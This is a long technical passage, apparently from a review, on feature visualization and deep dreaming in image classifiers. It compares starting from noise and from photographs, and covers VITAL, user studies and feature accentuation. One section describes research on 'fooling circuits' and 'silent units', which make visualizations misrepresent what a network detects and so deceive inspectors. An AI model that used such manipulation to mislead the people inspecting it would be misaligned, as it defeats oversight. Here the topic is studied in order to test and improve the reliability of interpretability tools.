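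*Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) reports that raising a class score with an adversarially trained classifier adds meaningful features, while doing the same with an ordinary classifier makes imperceptible and meaningless changes. The claim about ordinary classifiers holds when a program follows the plain pixel gradient without jitter, several image sizes or frequency weights. It is too broad as a general claim, since Google's network produced deep dreams without adversarial training.

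The main objection to adversarially trained networks is that they are not the network the user wanted to inspect. If a hospital's ordinary classifier mislabels an X-ray, retraining it adversarially and then dreaming on the X-ray reveals something about the new network. The original may have relied on fine textures that the new one has learned to ignore. The two can also differ considerably in accuracy:

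| Network (Engstrom and colleagues) | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy under attack, ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 76.13% | 0.13% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 57.90% | 35.16% |

The ImageNet network that Santurkar and colleagues used to generate images was only 45 percent accurate. Adversarial training reduced accuracy less on the nine classes of Restricted ImageNet, where Engstrom and colleagues report 98.01 percent for the standard network and 92.39 percent for the adversarially trained one.

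Engstrom and colleagues fairly object that regularizers add assumptions about what images should look like, which makes it hard to tell whether a smooth, colorful pattern came from the network or the regularizer. Their own images come from the network alone, but they show only what an adversarially trained network detects, which doesn't help someone who needs to understand an ordinary one.

The objection does not apply if the adversarially trained network is also the one in use. *MAGIC* (2022) uses a "quasi-robust" classifier, trained to resist only very small perturbations. It still classifies images with high accuracy, so the same network can both label images and synthesize them. But if a user already has a standard network, even this milder training produces a different one.

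### Vision transformers and other recent models

Many newer image models are vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers called a token. In each layer, a mechanism called attention can update each token using all the others, so even an early layer can combine information from opposite corners of the picture. Vision transformers have no convolutional channels, but a program can choose one entry in the list and raise it in every token, much as it would raise a channel.

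Zhu and Cangelosi did this with ViT-B/16, a transformer that divides an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and compared it with three convolutional networks. They started from noise and took 1,000 steps. For the "ladybug" class, all four networks produced red areas with black spots. The transformer's images were more diffuse and abstract, without clear boundaries between objects. MobileNet, the smallest network, tended to repeat several ladybugs or butterflies. In the transformer, layers 1 and 2 produced fine dots, lines and stripes, and the patterns became more complex by layer 5.

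The researchers attribute the diffuse images to attention, but they also observe that larger networks seem to produce more abstract images. Their transformer has about 86 million weights, while the convolutional networks have 4.2 to 25.6 million. Because they tested only one transformer, we can't separate the effect of attention from that of size.

Repetition is also a problem in larger models. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) tested two established methods, Fourier optimization and MACO, on several networks. Both produced highly repetitive patterns that were hard to interpret, on the older ResNet50 and on large transformers such as ViT-L-32. These images also appear to start from noise, since the paper reports that irrelevant areas remain mostly noise after optimization.

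Their remedy, VITAL, no longer maximizes an activation. It collects real images, either random examples of a class or the patches that most excite a neuron, and records the activations they cause in several layers. It then changes the new image until its activations have a similar distribution. For each channel, the program sorts the activations of the new image and those of the real images from lowest to highest, and minimizes

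(1/n) Σₖ (zₖ − rₖ)²

where zₖ is the k-th activation of the new image, rₖ is the average k-th activation of the real images, and n is the number of positions. Suppose an eye channel has the sorted activations 0, 0, 2, 9 for real images, and 8, 8, 9, 9 for an image covered in eyes. The sum of squares is then 64 + 64 + 49 + 0 = 177, so the program has a strong reason to remove the extra eyes. Because it sorts the activations first, the remaining eye can be anywhere. For neurons inside the network, VITAL also weights each activation by its estimated relevance to the target neuron, so that grass does not appear just because it was behind the animals in the real images. The program also penalizes total variation and extreme pixel values.

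Görgün and colleagues measured how often each network gave its own class images the intended label. They also tested whether CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with text, recognized the class:

| Network | Fourier: own label / CLIP | MACO: own label / CLIP | VITAL: own label / CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 21.3% / 6.7% | 29.4% / 12.9% | 99.9% / 66.6% |
| ConvNeXt (a newer convolutional network) | 60.1% / 2.8% | 66.1% / 7.2% | 100.0% / 63.5% |
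| ViT-L-16 | 25.3% / 1.7% | 44.3% / 3.9% | 99.8% / 68.2% |
| ViT-L-32 | 17.0% / 10.3% | 24.9% / 17.5% | 89.6% / 56.0% |

Fourier and MACO score low even though both methods raise the class score directly. Other class scores can rise even more, and the highest one determines the label. Görgün and colleagues attribute the low scores to irrelevant features in the images, which cause the network to misclassify them. The 58 participants in a study also gave VITAL's images better ratings and described them in words closer to the correct class.

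VITAL's images are easier to recognize partly because the method uses real images of the target. On ViT-L-16, CLIP recognized 68.2 percent of them, compared with 64.8 percent of real photographs that the transformer had labeled correctly. Such a score shows that the images depict typical examples of the class, which may differ from what activates the neuron most. If a neuron also responds to something absent from the chosen real images, VITAL is less likely than activation maximization to reveal it.

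Zhu and Cangelosi made the transformer ViT-B/16 mislabel photographs of a ladybug, a monarch butterfly and a pineapple without noticeably changing them. They allowed each pixel value to move by about 13 gray levels, five times as far as for ResNet50V2, and say the transformer needed this for a comparable success rate. They do not report the rates, so the three examples are weak evidence that transformers resist such changes better. When they magnified the changes tenfold, those made for the transformer showed a grid or checkerboard pattern that was absent or weaker in those made for ResNet50V2. They suggest that the pattern may arise because the transformer divides the image into patches.

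If so, the grid is the transformer's version of the checkerboard noise in convolutional networks, and random shifts of at least one patch width should weaken it. Zhu and Cangelosi used random shifts for their images from noise, but their formula for altering photographs includes none. Without shifts and with a tight pixel limit, their photograph experiment tests adversarial perturbations rather than deep dreaming. A test of deep dreaming would run the transformer on the same photographs with random shifts, several image sizes and no pixel limit.

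## What does starting from a photograph show that starting from noise does not?

Starting from a photograph usually produces a different picture than starting from random pixels, even when the program increases the activation of the same channel in the same network. A photograph gives the network a real scene to build on, but the scene's content mixes with whatever the network adds. Noise avoids this problem because it contains nothing recognizable, but the finished image may be unlike anything the network normally processes.

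### Where the search begins and ends

Activation maximization is a non-convex problem, as Zhu and Cangelosi note, so the activation can have many separate peaks. The starting point determines which peak gradient ascent climbs.

Suppose a neuron responds to both red and green peppers, and a picture has only two values, r for red and g for green, each between 0 and 1. The neuron's activation is |r − g|, which reaches its maximum of 1 at both pure red (1, 0) and pure green (0, 1). If we start from a photograph of a green pepper at (0.3, 0.6), each step to increase the activation lowers the red and raises the green until the picture reaches (0, 1). A photograph of a red pepper at (0.7, 0.2) leads to (1, 0). Noise at (0.51, 0.50) also leads to red, but only because of a difference of 0.01. A full-sized noise image has many such small differences, so one part may turn red and another green.

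Several noise starts would find both peaks in this example, but for real neurons they often produce less varied images. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts in 2009, and most led to the same pattern. *Feature Accentuation* also reports that images from noise usually end up looking alike. Photographs lead to more varied results because they differ more from one another.

Even when runs that start from noise produce the same subject, some of the images are easier to read than others. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied the method to a model of brain responses to raise the predicted activity of a brain area that responds to faces. The restarts consistently produced face-like images, but the image with the highest activation was not the clearest face. Rounding differences on the graphics processor made the runs diverge even when they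 used identical random numbers. The paper recommends inspecting a set of restarts instead of automatically keeping the one with the highest activation. Researchers should still publish the whole set, because someone who expects a face and picks the clearest image will tend to pick a face.

When the program starts from a photograph, a wheel in the finished picture may have been there from the beginning. Subtracting the original shows what the program changed, but the change also depends on the scene, because the program computes the gradient from the photograph. When the program starts from noise, any recognizable shape must come from the network or the regularizers. Mordvintsev and colleagues say that the image produced by repeatedly processing and zooming into noise is "purely the result of the neural network". That is slightly too strong, since their banana image also needed a constraint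 that made neighboring pixels similar.

### The dumbbells with arms

Google's dumbbell images show why it can help to start from noise, which contains nothing recognizable. Mordvintsev and colleagues wanted to check whether a network had learned the essential features of an object and ignored the rest. A fork, for example, needs a handle and two to four tines, but can be any color. When the team generated dumbbells from noise, muscular arms appeared with them, which suggested that the network had failed to separate the object from the people who lift it.

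This conclusion would have been harder to reach if the researchers had started from a photograph of a gym. An arm in the result might have come from a person in the photograph, or developed from a pole or a shadow. The noise contained no people, and a preference for similar neighboring pixels does not specify the shape of an arm, so the association must have come from the network's weights.

The example also helps clarify a claim in *Feature Visualization*, which argues that optimization separates what causes a neuron's behavior from what merely correlates with the cause. An arm can help raise this network's dumbbell score even though it is not part of a dumbbell. Optimization can reveal such a cause inside the network even if a person would consider it a mistake.

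The images started from noise don't show whether an arm still raises the dumbbell score when a complete dumbbell is already visible. A researcher could test this by starting from a photograph of a dumbbell on a bare floor and changing it to raise the score. If an arm appears, it adds to the score even with the complete dumbbell in view. If only the dumbbell changes, the arm may matter less in that setting. Erasing the arms from the noise-started images and measuring the score again would show how much they contributed there.

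### Starting from the average of similar images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, chose a starting image between noise and a single photograph to show the different types of image, or facets, that activate one neuron. A "grocery store" neuron, for instance, has to respond to both a shopfront and rows of fruit. They suspected that ordinary activation maximization mixes the facets because nothing in the method specifies which one to produce.

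Their program works in six steps:

1. Take the roughly 1,300 training images of a class and record the 4,096 activations that each causes in a late layer of CaffeNet, the AlexNet variant.
2. Compress each list of activations to 50 numbers.
3. Place the images on a two-dimensional map, with similar images close together.
4. Divide the map into ten clusters.
5. Average the 15 images nearest the center of each cluster, pixel by pixel.
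6. Start activation maximization from each average.

Averaging the 15 images keeps the colors and layout they share and removes most of their individual detail. An edge that appears in only one image keeps a fifteenth of its contrast. The researchers report that 15 images worked better than 1, 50, 100 or 200, though they do not show the comparison.

The "bell pepper" neuron produced separate images of red, yellow and green peppers, alone and in groups. The "grocery store" neuron produced rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and the front of a store. For neurons inside the network, Nguyen and colleagues used the 1,000 validation images or patches that activated each neuron most. They found several facets at every level, and more in the later layers.

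Some of the grocery store images activated another class more than the intended one. The network's top labels for two of them were "custard apple" and "fig", ahead of "grocery store". This makes some sense because many training images of grocery stores show mostly fruit.

The method's weakness is that the average image it starts from may already contain some of the features seen in the result. A red average tends to lead to a red pepper, so the color alone is not strong evidence about the neuron. The program also returns ten images whether the neuron has ten facets or only one. Generating images for the pepper neuron from averages of unrelated classes would help show how much of each result comes from the starting image.

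*Feature Visualization* says that this approach had limited success and proposes another way to get variety. Its program optimizes several images together and adds a term that rewards differences between them:

C = −Σ cos(Gₐ, G_b), summed over every pair of images a and b

G is a table of how strongly each pair of channels responds at the same positions. A single image optimized for one neuron in layer 4a suggested that the neuron detected the top of a dog's head. Some of the varied images had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron mainly responded to fur texture. Photographs that activated the neuron supported this, including one of a spoon with a similar texture and color. However, pushing the images to differ can also add unrelated details, such as eyes.

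| Start | What it contains before the first step | What the result can help to show | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Nothing recognizable | What raises the activation in general | The image may be unlike the network's usual inputs |
| Average of similar images | Shared colors and a rough layout | One type of image that activates the neuron | The choice of clusters influences the answer |
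| Photograph | A complete scene | What would raise the activation in that scene | A viewer may credit the network with content from the photograph |

### Do noise-started images help people predict activations?

If an image shows what a neuron detects, people should be able to use it to predict which photographs will activate the neuron. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this with channels of GoogLeNet in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw reference images for a channel, then had to pick which of two new photographs activated it strongly; the other activated it weakly. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

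The references were either images synthesized from noise with the method from *Feature Visualization* or real photographs. In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82 percent of the time with synthetic images and 92 percent with photographs. They were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. Without references, they did little better than chance.

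A second experiment with 23 participants compared ways of presenting the references. When participants saw only one strongly activating image as a reference, their accuracy was 65 percent with synthetic images and 73 percent with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people. In the first experiment, participants did slightly better on channels that researchers had picked for being easy to interpret than on random ones, but the difference was not significant.

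The synthetic images clearly helped participants, so they are not meaningless. But the task may have favored photographs, because participants could match the reference photographs to the new ones by their general look. The researchers also chose photographs with extreme activations, which made the task easier than predicting the response to an ordinary photograph.

A later experiment removed most of that advantage. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. They placed one square where it lowered the activation most and the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. Both copies showed the same scene, so a general resemblance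 to the references was much less useful.

The researchers assigned 50 online participants to each of five conditions:

| Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Synthetic images | About 67% |
| Natural photographs, a mixture of both kinds, or photographs with all but one patch blurred | 66% to 67% |
| None | 60% |

Only the condition without references differed significantly from the others. Two simple rules that used no references each reached about 63 percent accuracy: choosing the copy in which the main object was more visible, and choosing the copy whose covered area had less contrast. The two lead researchers also did the task and were only 1 to 6 percentage points more accurate than the online participants.

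These results count against the idea that synthetic images give people special insight into causes. They do not rule out a smaller benefit for some neurons, since accuracy varied considerably between channels. Zimmermann and colleagues also point out that a square of fixed size cannot neatly cover every feature.

Neither study tested images that started from photographs. The covered-square task would be a good way to test them because it depends on which parts of one particular photograph matter. Participants could see an amplified version of that photograph and then predict which covered square would lower the activation more.

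### Networks built to mislead

An image can be misleading even when people read it correctly. For *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues built networks that classify photographs almost normally but, under activation maximization, produce images that misrepresent what the networks detect.

Their "fooling circuit" combines a neuron F that detects feathers, a neuron D that detects donuts, and a small classifier E. The classifier outputs 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for an image made by activation maximization. A new neuron A then computes

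B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C

where k is a large number. Suppose k is 100. A photograph of feathers might give F = 8, D = 3 and E = 1, so B is 0, C is 8 and A outputs 8. A synthetic image might give F = 2, D = 30 and E = 0, so B is 30, C is 0 and A outputs 30. On photographs, neuron A therefore detects feathers, but activation maximization draws a donut.

The classifier, trained on about 1.28 million photographs and 472,500 images from different stages of optimization, correctly classified 99.49 percent of new images. Replacing every visualization in GoogLeNet's last layer lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. Replacing the donut neuron with a fixed pattern made activation maximization produce the *Mona Lisa*.

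A second trick uses "silent" units, which remain at zero for every training photograph. Activation maximization usually produces much higher activations than photographs do, so the researchers added units that switch on only above the natural range and then dominate the result. In one layer of ResNet-50, all 512 channels produced nearly identical images, while the network's accuracy did not change.

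The silent units also worked when Geirhos and colleagues started from a randomly selected photograph instead of noise, so starting from a photograph does not protect against this kind of manipulation. Stopping early might protect against it, because the added units stay off while the activation remains within the natural range. The researchers acknowledge that limiting the activation this way could defeat their method, but they expect that someone could design a manipulation to get around the limit.

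They did not report the same test for the fooling circuit. If the starting image is a photograph, the classifier should output 1 at first, so the first steps would strengthen the feathers. The circuit could switch to donuts later if the classifier began to classify the altered photograph as synthetic. Someone who wanted to deceive an inspector could also train the classifier on dreamed photographs.

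### Comparing activity inside the network

Most developers don't deliberately build misleading networks, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary GoogLeNet. They asked whether a synthetic cat activates the network in the same way as a photograph of a cat. Their measure, path similarity, is the correlation, layer by layer, between the activations that two images cause inside a network:

sₗ(x, y) = ρ(fₗ(x), fₗ(y))

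Here fₗ(x) is the list of activations that image x causes in layer l, and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the activations in each list from lowest to highest and compares the two rankings. It is 1 if the rankings match, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Unrelated photographs can still activate many of the same neurons, so the researchers put the result on a scale between two baselines:

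normalized similarity = (s_synthetic − s_different) / (s_same − s_different)

The baseline s_same is the similarity between photographs of the same class, and s_different is the similarity between photographs of different classes. s_synthetic is the similarity between synthetic images and photographs of their intended class. For example, if s_same is 0.5, s_different is 0.3 and s_synthetic is 0.32, the normalized similarity is (0.32 − 0.3) / (0.5 − 0.3), or 0.1. A synthetic cat is then only slightly more similar to real cats than an airplane is.

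The researchers randomly chose ten classes and made ten images for each. The normalized similarity was roughly zero through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Other measures of correlation gave the same result.

An ordinary change of dataset doesn't explain why the synthetic images did so badly. The researchers calculated new baselines from two other collections of photographs, one of which contained only objects outside ImageNet's classes. In all but the last few layers, photographs of the same class still resembled each other much more than the synthetic images resembled real ones.

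The researchers conclude that these visualizations do not explain how the network processes natural images. The experiment strongly supports a narrower claim, that the synthetic images produce different overall activity in most layers. An image full of cat ears could activate the right ear detectors and still have low path similarity, because photographs of cats also activate detectors for fur, furniture and floors. The test covered only class neurons in one network, so it doesn't show how visualizations of neurons in the middle layers would score.

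High similarity would not be enough either. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a neuron that detects grass in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A realistic image of a cow on grass could pass the test but lead a viewer to think the neuron detects cows.

### What a maximum leaves unknown

Even a perfect search for the strongest activation would leave much of a neuron's behavior unknown. Suppose the input is a single pixel whose brightness ranges from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Two neurons both give their lowest possible output, 0, for black and their highest, 1, for white. The first outputs 0 up to a brightness of 0.5 and then rises steadily to 1. The second rises steadily to 1 at a brightness of 0.5 and stays there. For medium gray, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs 1.

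Someone who knows only the outputs for black and white can't tell these neurons apart. The safest guess for medium gray is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 in both cases. Geirhos and colleagues prove more generally that no method given only an input with the highest activation, an input with the lowest, and both values can guarantee a better prediction for other inputs than guessing halfway between the extremes. This holds for neural networks and for several simpler kinds of function. For most of them, no method can even guarantee correctly telling whether a new activation is closer to the highest or the lowest value.

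The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not contradict the 82 percent accuracy of Borowski's participants. People's guesses may work well for the neurons that ordinary training tends to produce, but the theorem shows that the visualization alone cannot guarantee this. The researchers leave open how often the misleading cases occur in practice.

A photograph adds another known point, but a function can still behave unexpectedly between known points, so the theory also limits general claims based on dreamed photographs. A claim about small changes to one photograph is easier to support, because the gradient describes how the network responds to such changes. The claim becomes less reliable as the picture grows more different from the original.

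The theory also suggests that neurons that behave more simply should be easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 channels, starting from the 20 photographs that activated each one most. They measured how much the gradient changed direction between steps and compared this with how well people had understood the channels in an earlier experiment. Channels whose gradients turned less in the first steps were somewhat easier to interpret (correlation −0.36). How far the whole path strayed from a straight line showed no relationship with interpretability. Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence very preliminary, but it suggests that the first few changes to a photograph may be more informative than the finished dream.

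### Later methods and checks

One response to these criticisms is to match the activations of real images instead of maximizing one activation, as VITAL does. Görgün and colleagues compared VITAL with DeepInversion, an earlier method that uses statistics of real images. On ResNet50, the network gave the intended label to all of DeepInversion's class images, but CLIP recognized only 29.9 percent of them, less than half the share it recognized of VITAL's images. A network's own label is therefore a poor test of whether people or other networks can recognize the image.

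In VITAL's user study, 58 participants rated from 1 to 5 how well images matched a class name and how well images of inner neurons matched real examples. VITAL received about ten times as many scores of 4 or 5 as the other methods. Participants also described class images in their own words. Even for VITAL's weakest images, those at the fifth percentile, the descriptions had a similarity to the correct class name of about 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the other methods.

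These tasks mainly measure whether people recognize the intended subject, which is useful but different from predicting how an activation will change when part of a photograph changes. A high path similarity would be weaker evidence for VITAL than for other methods, because VITAL directly matches activations in several layers. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that their images don't render complex spatial arrangements well and that the field lacks agreed measures of quality.

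VITAL can still expose learned associations like the one between dumbbells and arms. When the researchers visualized the neurons most relevant to "pineapple", some appeared to detect groups of fruit. Many of the training images show pineapples in such groups.

Engstrom and colleagues objected to regularizers. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends their objection to other hand-designed constraints, including VITAL's, and proposes an alternative called EnergyDPS. A researcher can at least check whether a pattern still appears with a different regularizer.

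Researchers still start from noise, including when they visualize features that involve many neurons. *SALVE* (2025) does this for features found by a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits a layer's activity into parts, only a few of which are active at once. *Probing the Probes* (2025) made images for directions in a network's activity that represent concepts such as "car" and "cat", and found them consistent with real images that fit each direction well.

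*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) made a similar comparison for a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. One feature was most active at three stages. At two of them, with activations of 6.7 and 3.4, images from different random starts showed a human figure, as did the real examples that activated the feature. At the third, with an activation of 1.8, the images were plain. This agreement between random starts and real examples makes "human figure" a reasonable label, but only for the first two stages mentioned.

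Geirhos and colleagues advise using feature visualization to suggest ideas, not to confirm them, and always comparing it with real images. But someone can also manipulate this comparison by altering a network to change which photographs activate a neuron most.

### Which criticisms apply to photographs?

| Criticism of noise-started images | Evidence for photograph starts |
|---|---|
| Silent units can produce false images | Geirhos and colleagues showed that this also works from a photograph |
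| A fooling circuit can produce false images | Untested in that study; the classifier learned from noise-started images |
| Activity inside the network differs from that for natural images | *Feature Accentuation* found that it also drifts away from natural activity if nothing constrains it |
| The highest activation does not determine the response to other images | This also applies to general claims based on photographs |
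| People predict activations no better than with natural images | Borowski and colleagues and Zimmermann and colleagues did not test photograph starts |

Unlike noise, a photograph produces natural activity in every layer of the network at the start. Without a constraint, the program can lose this advantage as it changes the picture.

### How to inspect one neuron

The different starts are most useful together, because each has different weaknesses. Suppose a researcher suspects that a channel in layer 4c of GoogLeNet detects wheels. A reasonable inspection could go as follows:

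1. **Measure real photographs.** Run a large collection of photographs through the network. Save the nine that activate the channel most, along with some that activate it moderately, and record the highest natural activation.
2. **Dream on unrelated photographs.** Choose five in advance, such as a cloud, a kitchen, a street, a forest and a face. Record the channel's activation for each, then amplify the channel with the same settings. Save one picture before the activation leaves the natural range and another at the end.
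3. **Start from noise.** Make five images from different random pixels, using the same image sizes, number of steps and regularizers. Keep all five, not just the clearest.
4. **Repeat with an untrained network.** Use the same architecture with random weights, and run it on the same photographs and noise. Read the channel before ReLU so that it does not start with a gradient of zero.
5. **Hide the labels.** Mix the pictures from the trained and untrained networks and ask someone who does not know the hypothesis to describe what they show.

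The untrained network is a useful comparison because a strongly altered picture alone is not evidence of a learned feature. If the untrained network produces similar patterns, they probably come from the architecture, the procedure or the viewer's imagination.

| Result | What it suggests | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| All starts and the top photographs show wheels, but the untrained network does not | The channel detects wheels or something that closely resembles them | Other round objects |
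| The top photographs show whole cars, but the synthetic images show only wheels | The rest of the car may only accompany the wheels | Wheels without cars, and cars with their wheels covered |
| The street produces wheels and the kitchen produces plates | The channel has several facets, or the photographs are shaping the result | Averages of similar images, and photographs of plates |
| The synthetic images agree with one another but not with the top photographs | Optimization may have found an unnatural way to activate the channel, or someone may have altered the network | The pictures saved within the natural range, and path similarity |
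| Only photographs that already contain round objects produce wheels | The result depends heavily on the start | More photographs and more noise starts |
| Nothing agrees | The channel may respond to unrelated things, or have no simple description | Combinations of neurons |

Some neurons do respond to a mixture of unrelated things. *Feature Visualization* shows one in layer 4e that responds to cats, foxes and cars. Five runs that start from noise might show only the cats, while photographs that moderately activate the neuron could reveal the cars.

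Even when amplified pictures agree on what a channel detects, that interpretation is still a hypothesis to test on unoptimized photographs. Suppose a street scene gives the channel an activation of 9. Covering the wheels lowers it to 2, while covering an equally large part of the car's body lowers it only to 8.5. A photograph of a ship's steering wheel gives 7, and a plain dinner plate gives 1. In this invented case, "round shape with spokes" would describe the channel better than "car wheel", even if every amplified picture looked like a car wheel.

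## Can the change be confined to what the network saw in the photograph?

A dreamed photograph would explain a network's response better if the program changed only what the network had detected. Feature accentuation is meant to do this. The program starts from the photograph and amplifies a feature, while a penalty keeps the activity in an early layer close to what the original photograph produced. The feature can be a neuron, a channel, a class score or any weighted combination of neurons. *Feature Accentuation* presents the method as a way to get visible, meaningful changes from an ordinary network, without adversarial training or a second network that generates images.

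### A penalty inside the network

The program searches for the picture x that maximizes the average of

a(τ(x)) − λ ‖Φ(τ(x)) − Φ(τ(x₀))‖

over random transformations τ, which are mostly crops. Here x₀ is the photograph, a is the activation of the chosen feature, and Φ is the list of activations in an early layer. The number λ sets how heavily the distance counts. The program changes weighted Fourier components instead of pixels.

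The program crops both pictures in the same place before comparing them. If it cropped one around an iguana's head and the other around a branch, the distance would be large even if the full pictures were identical. With matching crops, the distance starts at zero and grows only when the picture changes.

To see the effect of λ, suppose that moving the early-layer activity a distance d from the original can raise the feature's activation by at most 6d − d². The first changes raise it by about 6 per unit of distance, and later ones by less. Moving further helps only while it raises the activation by more than λ per unit of distance.

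| λ | Best distance from the original | Rise in activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.75 |
| 6 or more | 0 | 0 |

When λ is 6 or more, the picture doesn't change at all because the formula uses the plain distance. If it used the squared distance, the penalty for tiny changes would be almost zero, and the program would always make some.

In real pictures, too, λ matters only within a limited range. Above it, the result looks just like the photograph, and below it, just like a result without any penalty. The researchers looked for this range with 50 random photographs and two networks, GoogLeNet and VGG11, raising the second-highest class score in each photograph. The range differed considerably between the networks but much less between photographs, so a user can find a good λ once and keep it for that network and layer. A good λ may also depend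 on the kind of target, since the researchers used values between 1 and 10 to raise class scores in one experiment and 0.1 to raise single neurons in another.

An unchanged picture is hard to interpret unless the user has checked λ, because a high λ can prevent any change. A high λ can also hide a feature the network really relies on. If arms raise a network's dumbbell score, for example, the penalty might still prevent an arm from being added to a photograph of a bare floor, because the arm would greatly change the early-layer activity. The researchers acknowledge that exposing a misleading association may require a picture that departs from the original.

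### Where to measure the distance

A penalty on pixel distance leaves faint patterns across the whole picture, as we saw with the gray stripes. A penalty on distance in a late layer allows distorted, hallucinated features. Late layers can respond almost identically to a coherent animal and a jumble of its parts, so the program can rearrange the picture with little penalty. Early layers respond to edges and textures at particular places, so adding a new edge to the background increases the distance in those layers more than strengthening an existing edge does.

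The researchers got similar, good-looking results from several early layers and usually chose mixed3a, an early layer of GoogLeNet. For AlexNet, VGG11, SqueezeNet and ResNet18, they used the ReLU layer closest to a quarter of the way through the network and adjusted λ for each. All five networks are convolutional, so these examples do not show whether the same method works for vision transformers.

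### Crops, noise and step size

At each step, the program makes 16 randomly transformed copies of the picture, calculates the objective for each, and averages the results. As with jitter, changes that help in only a few copies partly cancel out.

Small crops zoom in on parts of the picture. Suppose a neuron draws a pattern that fills 40 percent of the width of whatever the network receives. In a crop 99 percent as wide as the picture, the pattern takes up about 40 percent of the picture's width. In a crop 5 percent as wide, it takes up only 2 percent. Small crops therefore sharpen the detail, but on their own they scatter tiny hallucinations over the picture. The researchers got the best balance by mixing crops from 5 to 99 percent of the picture's size.

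The method usually adds some random noise to the pixels as well, though it also works without it. Moderate noise tends to concentrate the changes in fewer areas. With a lot of noise, the penalty dominates and the picture doesn't visibly change. A step size that works when starting from noise can be too large for a photograph. The first few steps may then take the picture so far from the original that it never comes back.

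### The iguana and the school bus

The iguana photograph raises several GoogLeNet class scores. Accentuating each one turns the animal into an example of that class while keeping much of the scene. In one example, the iguana becomes more like a terrapin, a kind of turtle.

The researchers then accentuated the classes whose scores the iguana photograph had lowered most, including "school bus", and the animal's appearance in the image changed drastically. The network had not associated the iguana with a school bus, but a viewer who saw only the result might think it had.

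If a photograph is already full of the feature, small changes may no longer raise the activation, and the program then leaves the picture unchanged. Suppose the "school bus" score can reach 20 at most. A photograph of a bus that already scores 19 can gain only 1, while one of an iguana that scores −5 can gain 25. The size of the change depends partly on how much the score can still rise, so it does not measure how much of the feature was present. The penalty does not correct this, because it applies equally to features that are present or absent.

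The researchers combine accentuation with an attribution map of the original photograph. They use the map as a mask, so the accentuated picture shows only in regions that contributed enough to the network's response.

The scale of the map is important. A heatmap program usually scales the colors to the values in one photograph, so the region with the highest value looks bright even if that value is tiny. The researchers instead collect attribution values from many natural photographs and choose two percentiles of the whole collection. If P₁ and P₂ are the values at these percentiles, a region with attribution u gets the visibility

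m = (u − P₁) / (P₂ − P₁)

with anything below 0 set to 0 and anything above 1 set to 1. For example, suppose P₁ is 2 and P₂ is 10. A region with the value 6 is half visible. If no region of the iguana photograph has a "school bus" value above 1, the mask hides the entire accentuated picture. A photograph packed with buses could remain visible everywhere.

The mask works with any attribution method. For class scores, the researchers used Grad-CAM, which combines a layer's activation maps according to their effect on the score. For channels inside the network, they used the channel's own activations, which already correspond to positions in the image.

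Masking removes most of the school bus problem, but the result depends on the attribution method and the two percentiles the user chooses. Masking also controls only where the photograph changes. If a region raised the "truck" score because of its color, the program might still draw the ridged side of a truck there, and the mask would leave it visible.

Ordinary gradients have the same weakness as the size of the change. In 2024, Lappe, Bognár and colleagues, in *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization*, pointed out that a gradient map can highlight pixels that would strengthen a feature even when that feature is barely active. They wanted to know why some neurons in macaques that prefer pictures of bodies also respond to certain objects. For each object, their program finds a picture of a macaque's body that activates similar features in an artificial network. It then gives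 feature i the weight

βᵢ = (bᵢ wᵢ)(oᵢ wᵢ) / (‖b ⊙ w‖ ‖o ⊙ w‖)

where bᵢ and oᵢ are the feature's activations for the body and the object, and wᵢ is its importance for predicting the neuron's response. A feature that is absent from either picture has a weight of zero. The program uses these weights to highlight regions in both pictures and does not alter them. The highlighted parts of the objects resembled parts of a macaque's body. This method avoids adding features that were never there, but the viewer has to work out what the two highlighted regions have in common.

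### Does the network process the result like a real photograph?

An accentuated photograph could look natural and still cause unnatural activity in the network. The researchers tested this with path similarity, the measure that Geirhos and colleagues had applied to synthetic images. They took 1,751 photographs that GoogLeNet had labeled correctly, from 50 random ImageNet classes, and altered each over 100 steps to raise the score of its correct class. They then compared each result with real photographs of the same class, excluding the original, which would have been similar in any case.

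Without the penalty, the activity drifted away from that of real photographs and toward that of images synthesized from noise. With a strong penalty, it closely matched that of real photographs in early layers but less so in later ones. With a moderate penalty, the accentuated photographs were on average more similar to real photographs of the class than those photographs were to one another. The researchers call such images "super-natural".

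Exaggerating what is typical of a class can produce a higher score than any real photograph would get. Suppose each photograph's activations are the sum of a pattern common to the class and an equally strong pattern of its own. Two photographs then have a correlation of 0.5, while an image that contains only the common pattern has a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with each of them.

This is good evidence that the penalty and starting from a photograph keep the network's activity far more natural than synthesis from noise does, but weaker evidence that the resulting image explains the photograph it came from. The researchers observe that an image can score highly by causing activity typical of other photographs, without staying faithful to its original. If a program makes every iguana more typical, we may learn more from it about iguanas in general than about the one in the photograph.

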